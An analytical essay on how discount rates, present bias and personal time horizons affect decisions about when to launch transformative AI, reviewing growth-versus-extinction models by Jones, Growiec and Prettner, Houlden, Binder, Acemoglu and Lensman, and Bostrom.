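# Discounting, impatience and personal time horizons as drivers of AI racing

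## Discount rates, time horizons and the choice to wait

Discounting means giving a benefit or cost less weight the later it comes. Savers, companies and governments all do it, and it also matters in deciding how fast to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy or human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could bring very large benefits, and sooner if developers hurry. It could also cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Extra years of safety work might lower that risk, but people who badly want the benefits soon will be less willing to wait.

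Racing here means developing AI faster, or with less care, than one would without a rival or deadline. The usual explanation is rivalry, but impatience is another, since a president near the end of a term or a founder in poor health may have reasons to hurry even without a competitor. Formal models mostly reduce the choice between hurrying and waiting to a single launch date, when transformative AI goes into full use and the world takes its one-off risk.

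### Pure time preference and the Ramsey formula

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a person marks down a future benefit when comparing it with a present one. At 3%, £103 due in a year is worth £100 today. Part of the rate may come only from caring less about what is later, which economists call pure time preference and write as ρ. Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) gave an early illustration, using a rate of about 0.75% a year. At that rate, an enjoyment today counts twice as much as the same enjoyment a century from now, and four times as much as one two centuries away.

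The rest of the rate for money comes from growth. An extra £100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so if people will be richer later, the same sum will do less for them. The number γ, called risk aversion, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the worth of an extra pound. With g for the yearly growth of consumption, the Ramsey formula is

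r = ρ + γg.

The British government uses a version of this formula to judge public projects. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) gives the current figures as ρ = 0.5%, γ = 1 and g = 2%, which produce a rate of 2.5%. The Treasury adds 1 percentage point for the chance that a catastrophe disrupts the project's benefits, for a total of 3.5%. Freeman and Groom, whom the Treasury commissioned as independent reviewers, recommended γ = 1.25 and g = 1.5%, and also subtracted half a percentage point for rare economic disasters. The risk of disaster can therefore raise or lower the rate. It raises the rate if the disaster would wipe out the project's benefits, but lowers it if the disaster would leave people alive but poor, because anything set aside for them would then be worth more.

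The formula gives a rate for discounting money, which is different from discounting welfare, a distinction Ramsey already insisted on. The growth term can drop out when the good is health or years of life, which is why the Treasury has applied a separate rate of 1.5% to health. Much of what people hope for from transformative AI is better health or longer life.

### May a government discount future welfare?

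Ramsey called discounting later well-being merely because it comes later "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of the imagination, though he went on to work out what it would imply. The philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued more fully in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992) that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. They treated the respectable reasons for discounting, such as uncertainty or the greater wealth of later people, as separate considerations that need not grow at a steady yearly percentage. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, reports broad agreement among moral philosophers that the rate of pure time preference should be zero.

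Economists have had this argument over climate change. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a pure time preference of 0.1% a year and a γ of 1, according to *Nordhaus on the Stern Review* (Mankiw 2006), which relays the objections of the Yale economist William Nordhaus. With growth added, Stern's discount rate for money came to 1.4%, according to *Debating Climate Economics*, still well below the rates in earlier climate models. Quiggin (2006), in *reviewing the stern review again*, complained that people were confusing this rate with the 0.1%.

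Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that the case for extreme immediate action depended decisively on the near-zero discount rate and the assumed value of extra consumption. One of his examples, reproduced in the Cato Institute's *nordhaus vs stern*, supposes a flaw in the climate that will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. By Stern's method, it would be worth paying 15% of a year's world consumption now to remove the flaw, which Nordhaus found absurd. The result is possible because discounting at 0.1% a year reduces the weight given to a loss two centuries away by less than a fifth.

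Mogensen defends a positive discount rate on moral grounds by appealing to agent-relative reasons, which depend on who a person is and whom they are close to. Parents have such reasons to favour their children, and a generation may similarly be closer to its successors than to people a thousand years away. Parfit argued that closeness gives no reason to discount grave harms. His argument seems especially strong for AI, where the harm in question is among the gravest possible.

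*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* offers another defence, arguing that a planner may rationally discount future welfare to allow for the risk that events outside the model will make the plan irrelevant. Discount rates justified this way, it argues, tend to be lower than the ones people display in practice. Strictly, this is an allowance for uncertainty, so someone who believes in ρ = 0 can accept it.

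The right rate of pure time preference is still disputed. The research centre CETEx urged the 2026 British review to set it to zero. Freeman and Groom kept 0.5%, though they conceded that there is little good evidence on what society prefers. Over a century, a rate of 0.1% leaves about 90% of a benefit's weight, while a rate of 3% leaves about 5%.

### Hazard rates and the effective discount rate

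A hazard rate is the chance per year that a bad event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard of 1% a year leaves about a 37% chance of surviving a century and no chance of surviving forever. If the hazard starts at 1% but shrinks by a fiftieth each year, the yearly risks add up to a cumulative risk of only about 0.5 over all future time, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 61%. A higher cumulative risk means a lower chance of long-run survival.

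Hazards make people behave as if they were impatient. A person with a pure time preference of 1% a year and a 2% chance of dying within the year should discount a benefit that only she can enjoy at about 3% a year. This effective discount rate is the sum of pure time preference and the yearly chance that death or loss of office will prevent the decision-maker from benefiting. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares theories of waiting from biology, psychology, economics and machine learning, and concludes that the hazard of not being able to collect is the most important source of discounting. It treats short-term behaviour as a rational response to dangerous conditions.

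Mortality explains only a little of the impatience that researchers measure, so we cannot infer how patient a chief executive is from their life expectancy. Tannira and Bettencourt note that death risk alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those observed in people and animals.

Models also differ in what their discount rates include. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and extinction risk, the rate may combine short-sightedness, fear of one's own death and fear of human extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models death separately and uses the discount rate only for pure time preference, so a 3% rate can describe quite different people in the two models.

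### When a year's wait pays

Tannira and Bettencourt's general rule is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and to act when the two rates are equal. For AI, suppose that everything an actor values comes after launch, and that a catastrophe destroys all of it. The growing reward is then the chance of a safe launch. Waiting a year is worthwhile only if that chance rises by a factor of at least 1 + r, where r is the rate at which the actor discounts the benefits of launch.

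If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the chance of a safe launch is 80%. To justify a year's delay at a discount rate of 3%, the year's work must raise that chance to 0.80 × 1.03 = 82.4%, cutting the risk to 17.6%. At a discount rate of 10%, it must cut the risk to 12%.

Now take a politician with a 25% yearly chance of losing office, who gains from the launch only if still in office. Suppose the year would remove all risk. Waiting is then worth 0.75 of the prize and launching today is worth 0.80, so the politician launches today. The general result is rather bleak. If the present risk of catastrophe is 20%, nobody whose yearly chance of dropping out is above 20% will wait the year, whatever the engineers achieve in it. (For chances this large, simply adding percentages understates the effect: losing office with a chance of 25% works like a discount rate of 33%, because 1/0.75 is 1.33.)

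The same rule gives the risk at which an actor stops waiting. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the actor does better to wait as long as the risk is above r/(r + 0.1), where r is the actor's annual discount rate.

| Actor | Risk must fall from 20% to | Risk accepted at launch, if a tenth of it goes each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r = 1% | 19.2% | 9% |
| r = 3% | 17.6% | 23% |
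| r = 10% | 12% | 50% |
| 25% chance of losing office | no level is low enough | 77% |

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) is the closest published version of this calculation. Its model does not include impatience. The reason not to wait is state risk, which accrues for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, for instance from nuclear war or engineered pathogens. The reason to wait is that transition risk, the one-time risk of developing or introducing a new technology, falls over time. The best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in the chance of success from waiting equals the yearly state risk. If state risk is a 0.1% chance of extinction a year and transition risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should accept a transition risk of about 1%.

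An actor who cares mainly about its own survival faces a higher hazard than humanity does, and so accepts more risk in launching. If that hazard is 1% a year, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 9%. Binder concludes that a safety technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 8% would persuade such an actor to launch at once, even though humanity as a whole would do better to keep waiting. Publishing the technique could then raise the total risk.

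State risk can also give a perfectly patient person a reason to hurry. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and tends to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low. A preference for an early launch is therefore not evidence of impatience by itself.

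### Present bias

So far the actor has discounted at a steady rate, and someone who does that sticks to a plan unless new facts arrive. Many people do not. Present bias means giving extra weight to the immediate present, so that a plan to act later is dropped when the time comes. The standard model has two parameters. A person values a stream of benefits u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on as

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …),

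where δ is the ordinary discount factor for one period and β, a number below 1, marks down everything that is not immediate.

The economist David Laibson asks audiences to choose between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour, and then between the same two massages a week from now. In *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2010), he concludes that people with quasi-hyperbolic preferences tend to choose patiently for the future and impatiently for the present. Suppose β, the extra discount on anything that isn't immediate, is 0.7, and δ, the ordinary discount for each period of delay, is negligible over an hour. Today the longer massage is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14, less than 15, so the person takes the shorter one. For next week, β multiplies both options, so the person chooses the longer one.

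A developer could go wrong in the same way. Suppose launching next year would carry a 20% risk, a further year of safety work would halve it, the yearly discount rate is 3% and β is 0.9. Today, waiting the further year is worth 0.90/1.03 = 0.87, against 0.80 for launching next year, so the developer sincerely plans to wait. Next year, β applies only to the delayed launch and lowers its value to 0.79, so the developer launches.

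Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* showed that people who discount hyperbolically have a reason to constrain their own future choices. By the same reasoning, a developer who expected to abandon a planned pause would want one that is hard to cancel. Ramsey had noticed a version of this problem between generations. If his contemporaries discounted more steeply over the first fifty years than afterwards, they would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would use the higher one.

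### What the rule leaves out

The waiting rule gives no value to life before launch. The politician in the last row of the table looks so reckless because they lose only the prize in a catastrophe. Real people also value the years they have left, and for them a high discount rate can even be a reason to delay the launch, since launching brings the risk of dying now and much of the reward later.

The rule also doesn't specify how much weight to give people who come after the actor, which depends on a choice between two moral views. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, while the impersonal view also counts people who might live in the future. Bostrom, who adopts the person-affecting view for his calculations, observes that individual deaths stand out on that view, while existential risk becomes a central concern on the impersonal one. A year of delay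 exposes existing people to another year of disease and old age. If future generations count fully, that harm is small compared with even a slight change in the chance that they exist at all. Two people with the same discount rate and the same estimate of the danger can therefore want very different launch dates. Bostrom warns in the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that factors outside his analysis would matter to an all-things-considered answer.

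### Four time horizons

The evidence on whether impatience drives racing concerns four different horizons, and a finding about one need not carry over to another.

A society's time horizon is longer than that of its members. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper about what very advanced civilisations might do, points out that a civilisation which has reduced its existential risks has little reason to discount strongly, while its members may still have high discount rates if they are short-lived. Ramsey's personal discount rate may also have differed from the one he thought right for society. He once told a private Cambridge society that he discounted the distant future, which seems to conflict with his 1928 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that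 Ramsey gave his personal rate in the talk and the public rate in the paper.

A term of office is much shorter, and the constant 25% hazard used above is a simplification. An elected leader is fairly secure for some years and then faces a large risk of losing office on a known date. Waiting a year therefore adds little risk just after an election, but just before the next one it may mean the leader is out of office when the wait ends.

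Investors' time horizons depend on the return they require and how soon they want their money back. They can often sell before the launch, in which case they care about how patient the next buyer is.

The last horizon is a person's lifetime. Ramsey showed that someone who lives for a limited time will save less than someone who lives forever, even without discounting the future. In Bostrom's models, the average person has 40 years left, or a mortality hazard of 2.5% a year. If that person has no pure time preference, the one-year rule makes waiting worthwhile only if the year's work cuts a 20% risk to just under 18%. Someone with about ten years left would need it cut to roughly 11%.

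## Models that weigh faster growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), includes the value of life without AI in its models, which the waiting rule left out. People already have lives worth living, and AI would make them richer but might kill them all. Jones asks how much extinction risk the extra growth is worth. The answer depends partly on impatience, but much more on how much extra money benefits people who are already well off.

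### How long to run a dangerous technology

Suppose AI raises consumption at a rate g for as long as it runs, and each year of running it carries a chance δ of human extinction. A planner, meaning an imaginary decision-maker who acts for the whole population, chooses the number of years, T. To keep things simple, Jones lets everything happen at once. The world survives with probability e^(−δT), and if it does, everyone consumes c = c₀e^(gT) forever after. Expected welfare is

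e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where N is the number of people, ρ is pure time preference and u(c) is the welfare a person gets from a year of consuming c. Being dead counts as zero.

Running AI for one more year costs each person δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything. It gains them g × u′(c)c, where u′(c) is the welfare from one extra unit of consumption. The planner stops when the cost has risen to equal the gain, which happens when

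v(c*) = g/δ, with v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

The quantity v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today.

The discount rate does not affect which T is best because, like N, it scales expected welfare by the same proportion for every T. An impatient planner cares less about both the centuries of higher consumption and the centuries of life that extinction would take away.

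The remaining parameter is risk aversion, γ. If g = 10% and δ = 1%, then g/δ is 10 and the planner runs AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. When γ is 1 (log utility), v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold. When γ is 2, v rises much faster, so consumption needs to grow by only 57%.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
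| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ is 2% instead, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so the planner never switches AI on for any value of γ in the table. With log utility, doubling the yearly risk cuts the planner's use of AI from forty years to none. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

The discount rate disappears only under the odd assumption that the economy stands still whenever AI is off. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* instead lets consumption grow at 2% a year without AI and lets the risk unfold over time. The best running time then falls from 37 years to 15 when γ is just above 1, and the planner no longer runs AI at all when γ is 2 or 3.

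Impatience also matters again. In the log case with 10% growth and 1% risk, the best running time is now 15 years at a discount rate of 4%, 10 years at 2%, and zero at 1%. Ordinary growth will eventually make people very rich, so a patient planner has little reason to risk the far future to make them rich sooner.

### The largest one-off risk worth taking

Jones's fuller model more closely resembles a launch decision. The planner either introduces AI permanently, at a one-off risk of killing everyone, or never introduces it. People are born at a yearly rate b and die at a yearly rate m, and consumption grows at g₀ = 2% without AI. The planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, discounted at rate ρ. Births lower the effective discount rate by adding people whose welfare counts, and deaths raise it, so the effective rate is ρ − b + m.

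Now suppose that AI brings unlimited consumption immediately but doesn't change mortality. For γ above 1, the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/(ρ − b + m)).

With γ = 2 and v = 6, the first fraction is 1/7. A year at today's consumption is worth 6 units of welfare, and a year of unlimited consumption only 7. Someone who cared only about the present would trade a certain 6 for a chance at 7 only if the risk of extinction were below 1 in 7. The second fraction lowers this limit because ordinary growth would raise welfare towards 7 anyway.

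Jones sets mortality at 1% a year. If ρ − b is also 1%, the second fraction is 1/(1 + 0.02/0.02), or one half, and the highest acceptable risk is 7.1%. That risk falls to 3.1% when ρ − b is −0.45%, because the birth rate then exceeds pure time preference and the planner gives the future a lot of weight. It rises to 9.5% when ρ − b is 3%, and it stays below 1 in 7 no matter how impatient the planner is.

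Impatience can triple the acceptable risk over this range, but γ has a much larger effect. At γ = 3 the limit is 2.6%. If γ is 1 or less, unlimited consumption brings unlimited welfare, and any risk short of certain extinction becomes acceptable. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1. But the British Treasury uses 1. Its reviewers preferred 1.25, which gives a limit of 32% when ρ − b is 1%. Experts on public spending disagree over these two values, and the difference between them changes the limit more than any discount rate could when γ = 2.

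The ceiling on welfare may not be fixed. Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that an infinitely rich person today can live better than one a thousand years ago, because they can buy medicines and machines that did not exist then. If AI raised the ceiling by inventing new things, the 1-in-7 limit would no longer hold.

### The value of life behind the strictest thresholds

*The Economics of p(doom)*, which Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner revised in April 2026, reaches much stricter limits. Their baseline has γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3%, and growth of 30% a year with AI against 1.75% without it. In this baseline, the planner accepts an immediate one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion support the larger figure.) The limit is 45% when γ is 1 and about 0.001% when γ is 2.

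These numbers are tiny mainly because of the value Growiec and Prettner place on life, not because of risk aversion. They set welfare to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their thresholds are consistent with present consumption of about 47,000 times that level. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones. People with so much to lose and so little to gain should hardly ever risk extinction. Changing only the value of life to Jones's raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that a planner would refuse anything not almost completely safe therefore depends heavily on how they value life.

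Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk, since it values the long boom afterwards. In their table, this holds for γ = 1. At their preferred γ of 1.5, the opposite is mostly true. The limit on acceptable risk is 0.08% at a discount rate of 0.2% and 0.28% at a rate of 3%.

Impatience matters most when the catastrophe comes late. Suppose AI is certain to cause extinction, but only after some number of years. In the same baseline, a planner with a discount rate of 5% launches if the end is at least 118 years away. At 3% the figure is 196 years, at 1% it is 613, and at 0.2% it is more than 3,500. Jones's value of life would bring these dates closer, to about 63 years at a rate of 3%, but the gap between patient and impatient planners would remain wide. If the yearly risk instead keeps rising with consumption and nobody acts to reduce it, the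 baseline planner never launches. (Models in which growth pays for safety can give a different answer.)

### When AI also lengthens life

Extra consumption runs into a ceiling, but extra years of life do not. Jones next supposes that AI halves mortality, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable risks change a great deal:

| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Unlimited consumption, same mortality | Unlimited consumption, mortality halved |
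| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the limit rises from 4.9% to 29%. According to Jones, this is because lower mortality and extinction risk are in the same units. Both affect the chance of being alive, so a person can trade one directly against the other.

The effect of impatience reverses as well. These limits are for γ = 2 and unlimited consumption, with the last two figures in the right-hand column worked out from Jones's equations:

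| ρ − b | Mortality unchanged | Mortality halved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3% | 9.5% | 21% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |

If AI lengthens life, the more patient planner accepts a higher risk of extinction. In the row for 1%, the planner's discounted total without AI is 325 units of welfare for each person alive today. Unlimited consumption raises it to 350, and halving mortality as well raises it to 467. In the row for −0.45%, the three totals are about 1,230, 1,270 and 14,000. Nearly all of the gain in that row comes from lower mortality, because a planner who barely discounts the future counts the benefit over a very long time.

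The 14,000 figure is questionable, though, because Jones holds the birth rate constant. Fewer deaths then make the population grow half a percentage point faster every year, forever. That growth almost cancels the discounting, so most of the 14,000 is the welfare of extra people in the very distant future. Jones responds with another example, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts. Doubling the length of life then doubles total welfare, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. This example supports the direction of the result but not the 90% figure. Houlden adds that if people discount their own later years at 1%, the limit drops to 25%.

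The choice is also only between developing AI now and never developing it. A planner as patient as the one in the top row would gain from waiting a year even if that year's safety work raised the chance of survival only from 10% to 10.1%. The 91% figure therefore doesn't justify hurrying unless safety has stopped improving. Bostrom's timing model addresses how long to wait when AI might lengthen existing people's lives.

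### Is extinction just everyone's death at once?

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same 10% chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two should not count equally, and that this view could lead to more cautious limits.

There is good reason to feel that a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones's model treats them as equivalent because births are proportional to population, so losing a tenth of people now means a tenth fewer at every later date. If a real population recovered, as it could, the loss would be limited to those who died, while a 10% chance of extinction would also put at risk everyone who might have come later. On the impersonal view, that difference is enormous. On the person-affecting view,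 Jones's equivalence is fairly natural, but then the extra future people behind the 91% figure shouldn't count either.

Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary version of the objection. Having children helps a family line survive one person's death, but not the death of everyone. They suggest that any extra aversion to extinction would act like a higher discount rate, and that their range of rates covers it. That doesn't work for a risk that strikes on the day of launch. Raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% in their baseline increases the immediate risk the planner accepts, whereas extra aversion to extinction should reduce it.

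### Who is the planner?

Models with a single planner also leave out disagreement between people. Jones points out that the poor gain more from extra consumption and so should be more willing to risk extinction for it. With γ = 2, g = 10% and δ = 2%, the average American would never switch AI on. Someone who consumes half as much would want to run it for more than five years, at a total extinction risk of about 10%. Someone who consumes a hundred times the average should refuse any yearly risk above roughly 0.014%.

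By this reasoning, the very rich people who run AI companies should be among the most cautious people alive. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or chief executives to make the decision, but think these people's public appearances and lives suggest exceptionally little aversion to existential risk. If they are right, the hope of greater personal consumption is a poor explanation for these leaders' attitude, unless their γ is unusually low. Longer life, a wish to benefit others or competitive pressure would explain it better.

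*Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a commentary that adjusts the fuller model, assumes for the sake of argument that society can decide collectively, which it calls "a big if". The planner's limit is a standard for judging a decision and doesn't predict what anyone will do.

### Pauses and safety progress

Jones's models treat the risk as fixed and, as he notes, leave out safety work, which Houlden adds. Houlden first considers a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and supposes that the pause lowers the risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. He finds that the pause improves welfare only if γ is close to 1 and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, the pause adds 3.27% to the discounted value of the future, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%.

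Houlden then lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by about 10% or 20% for each year of pause. At the slower rate, a 5-year pause lowers the risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. Planners with lower discount rates choose longer pauses. His original table suggested that planners with a higher γ would not pause at all.

That part was wrong. In August 2025 Houlden reported that his code had settled on answers that were best only among nearby alternatives, and that new code finds worthwhile pauses that the old code missed. For example, in his set-up with γ = 2, a discount rate of 2% and the slower fall in risk, a twenty-year pause beats starting at once, so the six-month result is a poor guide to longer pauses. The twenty-year result makes sense because delaying extra consumption does little harm to someone who gets little from it.

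Houlden also notes that a pause alone is unlikely to make AI safer. He assumes in his model that the risk falls during a pause, but in practice somebody would have to use the time for safety research.

### Learning about irreversible harm

A pause can also help by revealing whether a technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The technology may have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none will come.

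The planner adopts the technology in a sector when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the yearly chance of disaster, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the present value of the resulting harm. The planner adopts first in the sectors with the least potential for harm. Adoption is typically slow at first and speeds up only once the planner is fairly sure the technology is safe.

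Faster growth makes a gamble more attractive in most of Jones's cases, but in Acemoglu and Lensman's model it usually makes the planner slower to adopt, at least after an initial period. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the damage grows along with the benefits. If a permanent harm starts at £1 a year and grows by 4% a year, its present value is £100 at a discount rate of 5% but only about £17 at a rate of 10%. An impatient planner therefore adopts sooner. As the technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate, the present value of the harm grows without limit and adoption falls to zero. The planner loses very little by waiting in comparison, since nearly all the benefits lie far in the future.

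The people in this model are risk-neutral, meaning that γ is zero and an extra pound is always worth the same to them. In Jones's fuller model, risk neutrality would make almost any gamble on unlimited consumption acceptable. So caution doesn't require high risk aversion if the harm can grow without limit and nobody can undo it. However, the result depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that evidence of danger arrives at the same speed however widely people use the technology. If most dangers came to light only through use, the planner would learn less by holding back.

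In this model, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly, even if they discount the future at the same rate as everyone else. Rapid adoption is therefore weak evidence that an industry's leaders are impatient.

### What selfish people would spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

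The model has one extinction risk, which strikes after ten years unless spending reduces it. In the best plan,

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life,

where s is the share of income that goes on safety, effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, and the value of life is in years of consumption. Jones begins with deliberately low guesses of 0.01, 1% and 180, which give 1.8% of income.

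In his full baseline, people should spend much more, 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that devoting a whole year's output to safety would remove half of that removable part. It also assumes that people give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP.

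Impatience reduces the optimal level of safety spending, but even someone quite impatient who cared only about people already alive would want a large safety budget. Jones discounts at about 1% a year. Discounting the ten-year wait at 8% instead would roughly halve the present value of the life at stake and lower optimal spending to about 8% of GDP.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumed effectiveness of safety spending, because nobody knows how much safety a given sum would buy. Jones ran 10 million simulations in which the initial risk varied from 0% to 2% and the share of it that spending could remove varied from none to all. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

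Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general. Growiec and Prettner's planner would go further, giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, even with γ at 1. Much of that figure comes from the 30% growth that follows a safe launch, since people who expect to become so rich can give up most of their income and still be better off.

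## Models in which successful AI lengthens life

Jones found that a planner will accept a much greater risk of extinction if AI also lowers mortality. Bostrom counts only people who are alive today and asks which launch date for AI would give them the most years of life. In his models, impatience can bring the launch forward or delay it, depending mainly on how much better life would be afterwards and how fast safety is improving.

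### Launch now or never

The simplest model has two options, launching today and never launching. Without superintelligence (Bostrom's word for the AI in question, which he deliberately leaves undefined), the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine lowers everyone's yearly chance of dying to about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, and keeps it there. Life expectancy is then about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching at a risk x raises life expectancy if

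(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He thinks the more common comparison with Russian roulette is wrong because people who refuse to play are safe, whereas some 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die too unless something changes. How much risk the patient should accept depends on how much life the operation would add. If a successful AI launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good as present ones.

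But a patient whose surgeon gets better every year can also have the operation later, and this makes a huge difference to the result.

### Choosing the date

The timing model has five parameters. The yearly hazard of death is m0 before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m1 after a successful one (1/1,400, or about 0.07%). A launch today would carry a risk p0 of killing everyone. Safety work reduces that risk at a rate r, so the risk at time t is p(t) = p0e^(−rt). When the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105. Pure time preference is ρ, as before.

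If the launch happens at time t, a person can expect this many discounted years of life:

(1 − e^(−(m0 + ρ)t))/(m0 + ρ) + e^(−(m0 + ρ)t) × (1 − p(t))/(m1 + ρ).

The first part is life before the launch. The second is life after it, reduced by the chance of dying beforehand, by discounting for the delay, and by the chance that the launch goes wrong.

To find the best date, compare launching now with waiting slightly longer. Let L = 1/(m1 + ρ) be the value of life after a successful launch. Waiting gains people ordinary life at a rate of one year per year, and it also gains them r × p × L through lower risk. It costs them (m0 + ρ) × (1 − p) × L, since they might die before the launch and they value a later prize less. The gain and the cost are equal when the risk has fallen to

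p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r).

People should wait to launch until the risk falls to p*. If the risk starts at p0 and falls exponentially at rate r, the best delay is ln(p0/p*)/r, or zero if p0 is already at or below p*.

If safety never improves and nobody discounts, r and ρ are both zero and the formula gives 97% again. If the risk falls by 10% a year, it gives 19%. The first model therefore seemed reckless mainly because it left out the option to wait.

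The choice of 1,400 years hardly affects this result. Even if a successful launch made people immortal, the acceptable risk would still be about 19%, though it would drop to 6% if success added only 20 years to people's lives.

### A 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year

Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and the risk falls by a tenth each year. Without discounting, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to 18.6% (p*), which takes about 0.7 years. At a discount rate of 3%, p* is 15.1% and the best delay is 2.6 years, so in this example the more impatient person waits longer.

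This happens because the main benefit of the launch is extra life in the distant future. At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, while the current 40 years is worth about 18. Discounting therefore reduces the value of a successful launch from 35 times that of current life expectancy to less than twice, but a person who dies in a failed launch still loses the near-term years, which they value most.

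That changes if the launch also makes life better straight away. If life afterwards is q times as good as life now, the formula becomes

p* = (m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/q)/(m0 + ρ + r).

With q = 2 and a discount rate of 3%, p* rises to 24.7%. The present risk of 20% is already below that, so the best delay is zero.

Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, p* would only reach (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r), or 34% in this example, because people would still want to survive long enough to enjoy it. This limit is the earlier waiting rule, in which life before the launch had no value.

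Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year less the more years they already expect. Few people, for example, would take a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. He represents this with a curvature parameter like Jones's γ, but for years of life instead of consumption, and sets it to 0.26, a typical value from health economics. In the example with q = 2 and a 3% discount rate, this raises the best delay from zero to 1.1 years. The best delay is about two months if the parameter is 0.15 and 1.9 years if it is 0.35.

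### When impatience speeds the launch

Bostrom notes that discounting changes from a brake to an accelerator once life after the launch is good enough, but he doesn't say where the change happens. His formula gives the answer. An extremely impatient person cares only about the next moment. If the launch would make that moment q times as good, they accept any risk below 1 − 1/q. A perfectly patient person accepts some other risk, P, which is the value of p* when ρ is zero. For everyone in between,

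p* = [(m0 + r) × P + ρ × (1 − 1/q)]/(m0 + r + ρ).

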